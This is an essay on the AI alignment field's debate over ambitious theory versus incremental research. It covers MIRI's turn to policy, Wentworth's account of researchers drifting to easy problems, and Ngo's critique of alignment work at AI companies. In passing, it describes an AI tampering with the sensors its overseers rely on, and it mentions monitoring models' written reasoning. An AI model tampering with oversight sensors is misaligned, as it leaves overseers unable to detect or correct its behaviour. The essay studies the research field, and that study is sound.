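MIRI thought its new policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) gave MIRI's objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's staff hoped for a halt lasting "a very long time".

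MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that agent foundations work would yield significant results in time. Its leaders had considered redirecting the team, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, which he posted that August after more than a month out of a job.

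A reader asked why an organization that wanted a pause wouldn't pay for research to do during the pause. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the employee was glad it existed. Another MIRI employee, also speaking personally, later called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time".

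In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments can still prevent this. MIRI (2025) reported in its December fundraising appeal that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that journalists tended either to hail it as a must-read or to dismiss it. By then MIRI had a communications team of about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

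### What MIRI's move says about escape

Soares and Yudkowsky have gone on a book tour to warn the public that everyone will die, which would be surprising if they had been doing technical research to avoid politics. The policy work they chose is also uncomfortable. MIRI's message is about as alarming as Alfour could want, and asking for a worldwide shutdown is more awkward than asking for better safety tests.

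The move also fits the belief that policy was hopeless. MIRI wrote that until recently an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult that it put much more hope in alignment, even though alignment research had made little progress. People who hold that belief should change course when governments and the public start to respond, and MIRI did so within a year.

The timing supports the view that technical research was a way of avoiding policy work. MIRI turned to policy after about ten years in which technical research had been its main work, and only once its leaders had lost hope in that research. People who are avoiding an unpleasant task often get to it only when everything else has failed. MIRI's leaders had also been too pessimistic about the public, and were pleasantly surprised by how reasonably it reacted in 2023. MIRI had aimed most of its earlier outreach at people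 who might do technical work, so it had never really tested its low opinion of everyone else. Solution aversion would produce this kind of untested belief, which excuses people from unpleasant work. But it's also an easy mistake to make honestly, and for much of those ten years few politicians had any reason to think about AI.

The events of 2023 made policy work more pleasant as well as more promising, since it is less awkward to talk about extinction when senators are listening. They therefore don't show whether technical research had been a way of avoiding policy work. Evidence from before 2023 would be more useful, such as records of whether MIRI turned down chances to speak to politicians, and why.

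MIRI's history is also weaker evidence about theorists than it first appears, because the organization changed direction and most of its theorists apparently didn't. Demski and Scott Garrabrant, another of the researchers who left, have since joined a new group at an organization called Resolution, where they will continue developing theories of how minds work. Gillen, one of the group's five initial members, announced it in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. He thinks work to delay or stop the race toward superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical safety research, and he expects his own work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon. He is doing it anyway because he sees value in continuing to make gradual progress on what alignment will eventually require.

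Gillen clearly doesn't think policy work is unnecessary, and he probably doesn't think it's hopeless, since he gives it priority. The remaining explanations for his choice of technical research are a division of labor, avoidance, and a liking for theory, and he is open about liking theory. He thinks researchers need curiosity as well as fear of extinction, because those without curiosity tend to drift away from the deep confusions they have to resolve. A critic could call this a rationalization, but Gillen says publicly that other people's work generally matters more than his own, which suggests he isn't hiding much.

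### Should everybody do what they are best at?

The usual reply to the charge of escape is comparative advantage, the principle that people should specialize according to what they give up by doing something else. Suppose Ines could produce 10 units of research a year or 4 units of policy work, and her friend Omar could produce 2 units of either. Although Ines is twice as good as Omar at policy work, she gives up 2.5 units of research for each unit of it, while he gives up only 1. So if the field needs some of both, she should do the research and he should do the policy work.

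This reply holds only if a unit of policy work is worth no more than 2.5 units of research. Above that ratio, Ines should move to policy too, however good she is at proofs. Alfour evidently thinks the ratio is much higher. So does anyone who thinks alignment research can't succeed in time without a pause, because research that arrives too late is worth almost nothing.

Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, used the argument against MIRI's own decision. In a footnote to the strategy update, she agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted technical work that would help regulators, such as methods for setting safety standards, and thought experience with agent foundations could contribute theoretical frameworks to that work. She expected more from convincing scientists and decision-makers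 at AI companies than from new regulation within one to three years.

MIRI ended up doing some technical work with a political purpose. Its governance team studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that companies use to train advanced AI, or make the checks on a chip tamper-proof. An engineer can work on chip verification without ever meeting a politician, so such problems are a fairly good test for somebody who says that only a lack of political skill keeps them out of policy.

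Skills also change with practice. A commenter who had spent years talking to people outside the AI safety world wrote that one can learn to have constructive conversations with them. The commenter suspected that many others had the same "learned helplessness" about it that he or she had had two or three years earlier. If that's right, the current division of labor is partly the result of past avoidance. Ines is bad at politics because she has never done any, and being bad at it keeps her from starting. Ten more years of theory will strengthen the argument from comparative advantage, but they won't make her original choice any wiser.

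### Policy can be an escape too

Policy work has its own rewards. In its account of its book, MIRI mentions an interview with Ezra Klein and endorsements from Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, which is attention that very few logicians get. A campaign can also give its staff the quick results that theory lacks. ControlAI, for example, can count its supporters every month. Alfour himself also accuses many policy people of caring too much about respectability.

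Money is a less convincing explanation of MIRI's change. When MIRI asked for donations in December 2025, it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work, and the book had cost far more than it earned. The campaign raised $3.4 million toward a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. This money came more than two years after MIRI decided to leave theory, so it can't have caused that decision, though it may make MIRI less likely to return.

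Relief is harder to rule out. A theorist could say that campaigners are running away from a mathematical problem they failed to solve, and that calling for a halt lets them hand the hardest part to governments. The evidence would be about as good as Alfour's. Soares and Yudkowsky did turn to campaigning after their research had failed. They now believe that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before it attempts technical alignment. That belief would suit anyone who was tired of the problem, but people who weren't tired of it might well have reached the same conclusion after watching the research fail for years.

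## Do skeptics of moonshots follow the incentives of AI companies?

Company incentives have clearly influenced which alignment research people do, but there is much less evidence that they explain why anyone rejects moonshots. Most of the evidence is about prosaic researchers, who aren't necessarily skeptics of moonshots. Christiano, for example, worked on RLHF at OpenAI, but he also co-wrote the paper on Löbian cooperation and later ran ARC.

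An AI company can sell a model that follows instructions better, but not a theorem about decision theory. It also has reason to welcome any account of alignment that lets it keep building. Pay is also an incentive. A commenter on *What just happened?*, probably Wentworth, estimates that he could earn ten times his current income by making AI systems more capable.

### How easy problems can take over a field

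Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, opens with an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems because they are easy, not because they matter most, and he thinks most people in AI safety are doing it. Many of his readers deny this, but the essay explains the behavior without arguing that it happens. Wentworth takes that as given, links to arguments made elsewhere, and apologizes to the researchers whose thinking he is about to speculate about.

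His main explanation is selection. Two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place on a training program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. He has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it's very hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

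Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after each funding round 30% of those working on hard problems and 80% of those working on easy ones have their funding renewed. After one round, 15 people are still working on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After three rounds, about 1 person is left on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, so about 95% of those left work on easy problems, even though nobody reasoned badly.

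Wentworth points out that the easy problems could still be the right ones. The numbers would be the same if the hard problems were hopeless and everyone who left them was right to leave. But a newcomer who finds 26 people on easy problems and one on a hard problem shouldn't treat this as a vote of 26 to 1, because most of the people who tried the hard problems have left and aren't counted.

The model applies even without AI companies, since charities and universities also like to see results. It doesn't clearly favor theorists either. The work on FairBot produced quick, visible results, as Bob's work does. This kind of selection would therefore fill agent foundations with problems that yield theorems, whether or not they help anyone align an AI system.

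Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described something similar in a comment on *What just happened?*. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their thinking. It published nothing about these ideas and kept working on a theory of agents composed of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money. Kulveit thinks it might have grown, and made its members richer and better known, if it had pursued the ideas it dropped. This is one insider's account, and the group's funding has increased since 2026, so selection against it was not permanent. But Kulveit is surely right that funders rarely reward researchers for what they decide not to do, and another commenter pointed out that anyone can claim to have not done something.

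### The theory a company would choose

Wentworth adds a version of the selection story that does involve companies. The head of an AI company, whom he calls Sam, wants to win the race to general AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam may want it as political cover, or he may be sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own rationalizations. He consults two clever people. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view can be stretched to mean that racing is sometimes good. Sam makes Paul's view the official one and keeps racing. As the view spreads through the company, it becomes even more favorable to racing than what Paul believes. Wentworth jokes that he picked the names for no particular reason, but readers will recognize Sam Altman, Yudkowsky and Christiano.

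Paul could have formed his view entirely from the evidence, and so could every researcher the company hires for agreeing with him. The bias is in Sam's choice, because he would have endorsed Paul's view whether or not it was right. His endorsement is therefore almost no evidence for the view, and it's no evidence against it either. A critic who shows why a theory became popular in the companies still has to find something wrong with it.

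### Carol turns back

Selection takes several rounds, and Wentworth thinks many newcomers drift toward easy problems well before those rounds are over. His third character, Carol, also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would detect the problem, so people couldn't learn from their mistakes or train the system to do better. She wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier.

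She comes up with justifications afterward. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question at all, because her friends treat her work as useful.

Unlike the story of Alice and Bob, this one accuses people of distorted belief, and Wentworth has less evidence for it. He relies on his impression of the people he talks to and on a workshop where participants tried to solve puzzle game levels on the first attempt. They apparently kept making an assumption that simplified the puzzle, then insisted that the puzzle was impossible without it. People do think this way, but the workshop can't show how many alignment researchers chose their topics like this.

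Carol's justifications might also be true, since easier versions of a problem sometimes lead to the full solution. Wentworth says that somebody who has turned away will always find another rationalization, so Carol can't clear herself by giving him a good reason. One reviewer, who disliked the essay's armchair psychology, argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct decision to work where progress is possible. A few seconds is too short to judge where progress is possible, but Wentworth doesn't criticize Alice, who spends three months on the hard problem before leaving it.

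The same reviewer agreed that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Wentworth's main explanation for Carol, though, is recruitment through university clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks their typical recruits lack the technical skill to make progress on the hard problems, and he would prefer people with roughly the skill of a physics PhD. If he's right, more of the field's streetlighting comes from lack of skill than from loyalty to OpenAI or Anthropic.

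### What Ngo saw at the companies

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, he argues that alignment researchers came to justify their projects by predicting the consequences, and that such predictions are easy to distort. The future could go in so many ways that somebody who wants to join an AI company can nearly always think of one in which joining helps. He uses "pragmatic alignment" for a community that accepts these arguments and almost never calls out their misuse. He includes himself in this criticism and says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he went to OpenAI.

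Ngo's account of OpenAI begins around 2018 with three proposals for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors: Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate, and the recursive reward modeling of Jan Leike, who was then at DeepMind. But the engineering work these researchers did with Dario Amodei was on RLHF. Ngo thinks a farsighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done very little of that work differently. Amodei also pushed to build the much larger models GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed a model people could talk to about human values. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this inside the company.

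WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet, came next. Ngo remembers its leader, John Schulman, presenting it as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined for that reason. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

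DeepMind's leaders had expected general AI to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds, and they paid little attention to the first GPT models. Irving moved to DeepMind from OpenAI and persuaded colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which the team presented as an advance in alignment. The work also mattered for the later development of Gemini, DeepMind's main line of models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

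Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, whose first paper was about training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo complains that Anthropic had no such assistant to make safer, so its researchers invented one to have something to align. That assistant was the predecessor of Claude, the company's main product. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT came out.

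This history is good evidence that alignment researchers helped to build the companies' products. Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall. He says that people who promised to advance alignment faster than AI's general capabilities often did the opposite, and that he can't trust a community that said nothing about this. His history is weaker evidence about why they did it, because sincere researchers who thought they needed realistic models to study would have built much the same things.

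### Were they rationalizing?

Ngo's best evidence of motivated reasoning is how people talked about overhangs. An overhang is an unused reserve, such as a large stock of computer chips, that would let AI improve abruptly once somebody exploited it. Some researchers argued that faster progress now would use up the reserve and so slow later, more dangerous progress. Ngo noticed that people applied this argument to whichever input they wanted to speed up, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time, they assumed that something else would hold progress back later.

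Altman made a version of the argument too. He told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous amounts of money for chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. If Ngo's memory is accurate, that's a serious point against Altman, but a chief executive's insincerity doesn't show that the alignment researchers he employed were insincere. One OpenAI researcher, evidently not swayed by a company salary, replied that they had argued at the time, with everyone involved, that the honesty rationale for WebGPT was obviously poor.

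The overhang argument is also better than Ngo makes it sound. As another commenter explained, it is about how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, not when it reaches that point. Suppose that early work brings nearly dangerous AI forward from 2034 to 2030. Because the world has fewer chips in 2030, the remaining step to dangerous AI takes three years instead of one. Dangerous AI then arrives in 2033 rather than 2035, but researchers and governments get two more years to study nearly dangerous systems, and someone could sincerely prefer that to the later date. The commenter admitted that impressive AI attracts investment in chips. If early work brings in enough money, the chips also arrive early and the final step is just as fast as it would have been without that work.

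Ngo makes a similar accusation about DeepMind. He recalls colleagues saying that language models were a safer route to general AI than agents trained by reward. Researchers at all three companies then trained language models by reward, which he takes as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere. But people could reasonably fear an agent that learned everything from rewards in a simulated world, and be much less afraid of giving some reward training to a model that had already learned from human writing.

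Two replies partly changed Ngo's mind. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, which did a lot to persuade academics that general AI was plausible. He retracted the claim about Amodei after commenters told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's work on training models to write summaries with human feedback, because the researchers had foreseen that the method would fail if optimized too hard and had measured how much optimization it could take. Ngo replied that this moved him a bit toward thinking the RLHF work had been a reasonable bet at the time. He deserves credit for saying so, but the retraction also shows how easily people can read a bad motive into an incomplete record.

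Christiano's later career doesn't fit the charge very well either. He and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for ARC, which is far smaller. Someone who mainly wanted prestige or influence would be unlikely to make that move. Ngo answered that a few years at an AI company bring most of the benefits, so people leaving doesn't count much against his account. That may be true, but if both staying and leaving fit the account, neither is much evidence of motive.

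### Did good alignment work come of it?

Sam Marks gave the most detailed defense. He leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. Marks agreed that alignment research had made AI more valuable commercially. He thinks this is nearly inevitable, because many of the faults customers notice most are alignment faults. He also said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change what he does. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero without checking.

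He defended Christiano's decision to work on RLHF before moving on to more ambitious methods, using an ordinary argument about experimental design. Suppose a team trains a model by debate and it improves. The team can't tell whether the improvement came from the debate or just from the human ratings involved unless it has already studied what ratings can do alone. This argument would be just as good at a university with no product to sell.

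Marks also thinks the present situation could easily be worse. Today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, though he concedes that they sometimes cause moderate havoc. They write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. They are useful for tasks with no clear score, such as investigating another model's odd behavior, as well as for tasks like programming, where a computer can check the answer. He credits much of this to companies having built AI from language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of it down to luck. Their disagreement can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe how the last ten years would have gone without RLHF.

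Marks then offered a way to check his own motives. If he would be glad for every AI company to have his results, he probably isn't doing the research mainly to help Anthropic win. By that standard, he thought it might be a bad sign that he publishes less than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is dull, and some involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. But some of it would make models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race.

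That is the most direct evidence in the exchange that company incentives affect alignment research, and it comes from someone defending his work at an AI company. The incentive he describes affects what outsiders get to read, but not necessarily what anyone inside believes. It certainly hasn't led Marks to promote AI companies, since he advises people who want to improve the world that working to speed up their favorite one is very unlikely to be their best option.

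Another commenter argued against company alignment work without appealing to motives. Companies have to fix the problems that customers and executives can see, so they will fix them with or without altruists. Altruists should therefore work on problems that are harder to see, even though many of those projects will fail. This is a much better argument for moonshots than any claim about Carol's state of mind, but it has a gap, as someone pointed out in reply. A problem can be visible enough for a company to put some people on it, but not so visible that the world would halt AI development until it was solved. Extra people might still make a difference to such problems.

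### How a job can change a belief

Ngo can't show that working for a company distorted anyone's beliefs, because people may join a company whose approach they already like. To rule that out, somebody would have to assign people to jobs at random.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at international debating competitions, where experienced debaters are assigned at random to argue for or against a topical motion and learn their side shortly before the debate. The researchers paid them for truthful answers about what they believed. The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved toward the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in that side. The researchers also reported shifts in attitudes in a 2019 version of the paper.

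The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but people still leaned toward their randomly assigned position after an hour of argument with the other side, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove the bias.

A researcher who regularly explains an AI company's safety plan to journalists and recruits is in a similar position to the debaters, but for years instead of an afternoon. The comparison also applies to anyone else who has to argue for a position, including a theorist writing a grant application and a campaigner who briefs lawmakers every week. It doesn't apply to a researcher who runs experiments all day and seldom defends the plan. We can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be for any of these people.

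Similarly, in medicine, trials funded by a drug's manufacturer tend to favor the drug more often than trials with other funding. A manufacturer can get this result without falsifying anything, by testing its drug against a weak alternative or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Alignment researchers have even more freedom to choose a flattering test, because drug trials at least record whether patients got better. But the comparison fits a company's claims about its own safety methods better than its employees' opinions of agent foundations, because agent foundations is not a rival product.

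### What company researchers felt able to say

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, described in another comment how the company managed its researchers' public statements. If someone asked a researcher whether AI could threaten human existence, the advice was to call this science-fiction alarmism and steer the conversation toward health or the climate. Remarks that caused controversy led to a stern email or a meeting. Researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of internal lobbying. The early resistance came from middle managers who didn't understand the technology well, not senior leaders. The situation steadily improved.

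Outsiders listening to DeepMind's researchers in those years would have underestimated how worried some of them were, because the company had changed what they said, though perhaps not what they thought. Ngo reports a similar silence at OpenAI. He could find no public criticism of the company that Christiano made while working there, and he says that he and most of the other alignment researchers were no more outspoken. Outsiders who admired Christiano's work could then take his presence as support for OpenAI's whole strategy, including parts he seems to have opposed.

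The weight to give company researchers who dismiss a moonshot depends partly on whether colleagues who disagree with them speak up. Each researcher may be sincere, but if those who doubt the company's own approach tend to keep quiet, the opinions that reach the public will make that approach look more widely accepted than it is.

### Skeptics with nothing to gain

The strongest evidence against the charge is that people who oppose the AI companies have many of the same doubts about moonshots. MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations, yet they want governments to shut down the companies' main projects. Slepnev also doubts the field's usefulness, and none of them does so to keep OpenAI in business. They could all be mistaken, but their doubts show that someone can reach this view without being influenced by company incentives.

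Skeptics also have a respectable reason to want to be near the companies, since it gives them access to the most advanced models. Marks thinks many safety researchers should spend some time working on systems a company is about to release. They would learn how the effects of training carry over to new situations, notice simple improvements that a theorist might miss, and practice applying safety methods quickly. This is a good argument for doing experiments, but a weaker one for taking a company's salary. Marks also recommends government institutes and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and he thinks some company researchers should perhaps leave to join them.

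Social rewards don't all favor the companies, either. One commenter complained that people who have worked at AI companies get invited to give talks and appear on podcasts, while Garrabrant, whom the commenter considers much more intelligent, gets ignored. Two others disagreed, saying that in their circle, which is close to MIRI, a job at an AI company badly damages someone's reputation and people admire Garrabrant. A young researcher who wanted to be popular there would have an incentive to praise agent foundations.

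Ngo faces incentives of this kind too. A commenter told him that his contrarian essays had won him a lot of status, probably more than he'd had at OpenAI. Ngo had already conceded that he was fairly comfortable when he recommended independence, thanks to the money and prestige he had earned at OpenAI, and that readers should be more skeptical of him and his advice because of it.

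## Is rejecting long odds a bias?

Slepnev and MIRI's leaders doubt that agent foundations will pay off, though they don't profit from AI companies. Two of the charges against skeptics could still apply to people like them. They may prefer the field as it is because it is already that way, or they may dislike projects that will probably fail. People often give both explanations when they talk about moonshots, but rarely use them in print against those who reject a particular alignment agenda.

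*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky 2017), a long dialogue that supplements his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, comes closest to addressing this question. In 2010, a character called Eliezer is writing Harry Potter fan fiction to teach readers to think rationally. A masked visitor from 2014 describes a future in which the story has more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on its site, and asks how likely that success seems. Eliezer says about 10%. Pat Modesto, who knows fan fiction well, thinks 0.1% would be generous. Pat relies on the "outside view", judging a project's chances by how similar projects have done. Eliezer answers that a critic can make almost anything look hopeless by choosing a comparison group in which most things fail.

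The term "status-quo bias" comes up once, in a discussion with a character named Maude, who can't believe that an outsider might contribute something important to AI alignment. She argues that if the problem mattered, grantmakers would be paying people to work on it. When that becomes hard to defend, she supposes that experts have quietly decided to leave the problem until later. A visitor attributes her reasoning mainly to an instinct to stop people claiming more status than they have, perhaps with some status-quo bias. Maude doubts that Eliezer should be working on alignment at all, unlike a skeptic who accepts the problem but would rather fund experiments than theorems.

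*Inadequate Equilibria* comes closer to the charge that rejecting long odds is a bias. Yudkowsky describes people whose fear of trying and failing is out of proportion to the harm failure would do them, such as someone who liked physics but planned to become a nurse because success was certain. He thinks a person who has never wasted any effort is demanding too high a chance of success. This is advice about careers and ambition, and he doesn't apply it to the choice between alignment agendas.

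He doesn't recommend betting on tiny odds either. When Pat suggests that Eliezer might consider the story important enough to justify writing it for a 0.0001% chance, Eliezer replies that he never says that. He argues instead that his chance is about 10%. A theorist who follows him would tell skeptics that they have underestimated the odds, not that they are afraid of long ones.

The fan fiction succeeded, but Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue after he knew that. If his 10% estimates are accurate, about nine in ten such projects fail, and people don't usually write dialogues about the failures. One reader of the book objected that overconfidence is much more common than its opposite. If half of all people are 90% sure of something and the other half are 90% sure it's false, half of them are wrong, although each expected to be wrong only one time in ten. Someone else replied that groups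 differ, and that the people Yudkowsky met in person tended to underrate themselves. That may be true of his friends, but it's no reason to assume the same of a stranger who turns down a grant application.

### Which status quo?

Psychologists have good evidence that people favor an option because it is the current one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people a series of hypothetical choices. In one, people had inherited money and had to pick one of four investments. They were more likely to pick an investment if they were told the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial bias in faculty members' real choices of health plans and retirement programs. The real choices are harder to interpret, because a professor who keeps a mediocre health plan may just want to keep her doctor.

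The experimental result has held up fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two preregistered experiments, each with a little over 300 Americans, that repeated four of the original questions. The researchers found strong support for the bias in the questions about dividing a budget, investing money and choosing between college jobs, but little in the one about the color of a car.

A funder of alignment research does roughly that, dividing a budget, so status-quo bias could well affect funders. But it would favor different research at different times. At an AI company today, the current course is prosaic alignment. At MIRI in 2015 it was agent foundations, and for Ines, the logician who likes proofs, it will still be agent foundations after ten years in the field. The bias would make all of them slow to change, whatever they are working on.

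Several prominent skeptics have changed course readily. Hubinger came to favor experiments once there were capable models to study, and MIRI's leaders gave up the research their organization was known for. They may have made a mistake, but attachment to their earlier approach can't explain it.

### Would the skeptic accept a cut?

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check for status-quo bias. They imagine a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, which many people would say is bad overall. The test is to ask those people whether lowering intelligence would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. LessWrong's page on the *reversal test* uses the example of lifespan. People who oppose longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons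 to think the current length is best.

The reasoning behind the test is that intelligence and lifespan could take many values, but a small increase and a small decrease would both make things worse at very few of them. It would be surprising if the present values happened to be among those few.

The share of alignment funding that goes to moonshots is the same kind of quantity. Suppose it is 5%, and a skeptic opposes raising it to 10%. A defender of moonshots can ask whether she would cut it to 2%. If she says yes, and adds that zero would be better still, she passes the test, because she wants a change and so can't be clinging to the present share. The test is a problem only for someone who opposes both the increase and the cut, a position that is probably more common among funders than among outright skeptics.

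Such a funder might have a good answer. Perhaps only 30 people can do this research well, so extra money would go to weaker researchers, while a cut would drive away some of the 30. Or perhaps a research group is very hard to rebuild once it breaks up, which is a reason to avoid a cut but doesn't explain why an increase would be bad. MIRI's agent foundations team lost its home in 2024, and anyone who had opposed giving the team more money but was sorry to see it go should be able to say which of these reasons they had in mind.

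Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo is sometimes justified. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of justifying it, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. The test can't determine the right share to spend on moonshots, since a skeptic who wants to spend nothing on them passes easily and could still be badly wrong.

The reversal test does at least settle who has the burden of proof, which the two camps often dispute. In one long exchange about Yudkowsky's low opinion of most alignment research, a defender of prosaic work complained of a double standard. He wrote that every post about a prosaic method explains how the method might lead to success, so if MIRI thinks all of it is hopeless, MIRI has the burden of proof. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky hadn't meant to rank the agendas, and that he thought everything so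 far, including MIRI's own work, fell far short of what was needed. The reversal test would place the burden on neither writer, because neither was defending the current mix of research.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

Some evidence from science funding suggests that reviewers are hard on new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

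If reviewers were protecting their own subjects, they should have been generous to proposals close to those subjects. The researchers concluded that private interests didn't explain the pattern, and thought it was consistent with limits on how well people can evaluate new ideas. But a low score is a mistake only if the proposal deserved a higher one. Very novel research may well fail more often, so the scores alone can't establish that the reviewers were wrong.

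For alignment, the result gives reason to worry that moonshots nobody has heard of yet might be marked down for being unfamiliar, on top of the pressure to produce visible results that *The Field of AI Alignment* describes. Agent foundations is no longer new to the people who argue about it, so a skeptic who has followed it since 2013 isn't marking it down for that reason. She may be harsh because she knows it well, as the reviewers were with proposals in their own field.

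### A 1% chance or a certain improvement

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%. A moonshot has a 1% chance of cutting that risk by 20 percentage points, to 10%. A prosaic project of the same cost is certain to cut it by 0.15 points, to 29.85%. The moonshot's expected cut is slightly larger, at 1% of 20 points, or 0.2 points. Even so, the prosaic project may look like the cautious choice.

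The same preference would make sense with money. Most people would take a certain $1,500 over a 1% chance of $200,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. The first $1,500 matters more to them than any later $1,500, so they have good reason to accept a lower average in return for certainty.

That reason no longer applies if all that matters is whether the catastrophe happens. Then there are only two outcomes, and the choice of project affects only how likely each one is. With the prosaic project, the chance of catastrophe is 29.85%. With the moonshot, it is 30% in 99 cases out of 100 and 10% in the remaining case, which averages to 29.8%. People should therefore prefer the moonshot whatever their attitude to risk, because it makes the only bad outcome less likely.

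Calling the prosaic project "certain" makes it sound safer than it is, because the only certainty is that it slightly lowers the probability of catastrophe. Out of 10,000 worlds like this one, the prosaic project would prevent about 15 catastrophes and the moonshot about 20. In nearly all of these worlds, neither project would change what happens.

A person who trusts these numbers and still prefers the prosaic project must care about something besides the outcome, such as being able to say that their own work made the world safer. *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of desire can conflict with benevolence when combined with caution about risk. It can lead people to choose an option that is worse for the world, and if many people act on it, the result can be worse by all of their standards.

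A researcher can reasonably refuse to spend thirty years on a project that has a 99% chance of coming to nothing. A foundation has much less excuse, since it can fund many such projects and no one's career there has to depend on a single one. So if dislike of failure is distorting the field, it matters more in grantmakers than in applicants.

The calculation also doesn't support putting everything into moonshots. Suppose 100 moonshots each have an independent 1% chance of solving the same problem, so that a second success adds nothing. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and the expected cut in risk is 12.7 points. If the effects of 100 prosaic projects added up, they would cut risk by 15 points. On these numbers a funder should back 29 moonshots first, because the thirtieth would cut risk slightly less than a prosaic project. Prosaic projects presumably overlap too, which would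 justify a few more moonshots.

Small changes in the estimates would also remove the moonshot's advantage. The two projects are equally good if the moonshot's real chance of success is 0.75% instead of 1%, and nobody can tell those chances apart in research of this kind. Even at 1%, they are equal if the theory also has a 1% chance of speeding up AI enough to add 5 points of risk. Ngo conceded that he had no full answer to that worry about a deep theory of intelligence. Skeptics can therefore prefer the prosaic project because they doubt the 1% estimate, even if they don't dislike failure.

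### Why the best-looking project disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a general reason to distrust the highest of several estimates. Suppose a funder is comparing ten projects, each of which would really produce 1 unit of progress. The funder has only estimates, which are right on average but typically miss by about 3 units in either direction. The highest of the ten will average about 5.6, so a funder who picks that project expects about 5.6 units and gets 1. None of the estimates was biased, but by choosing the highest, the funder chose the one with the largest overestimate.

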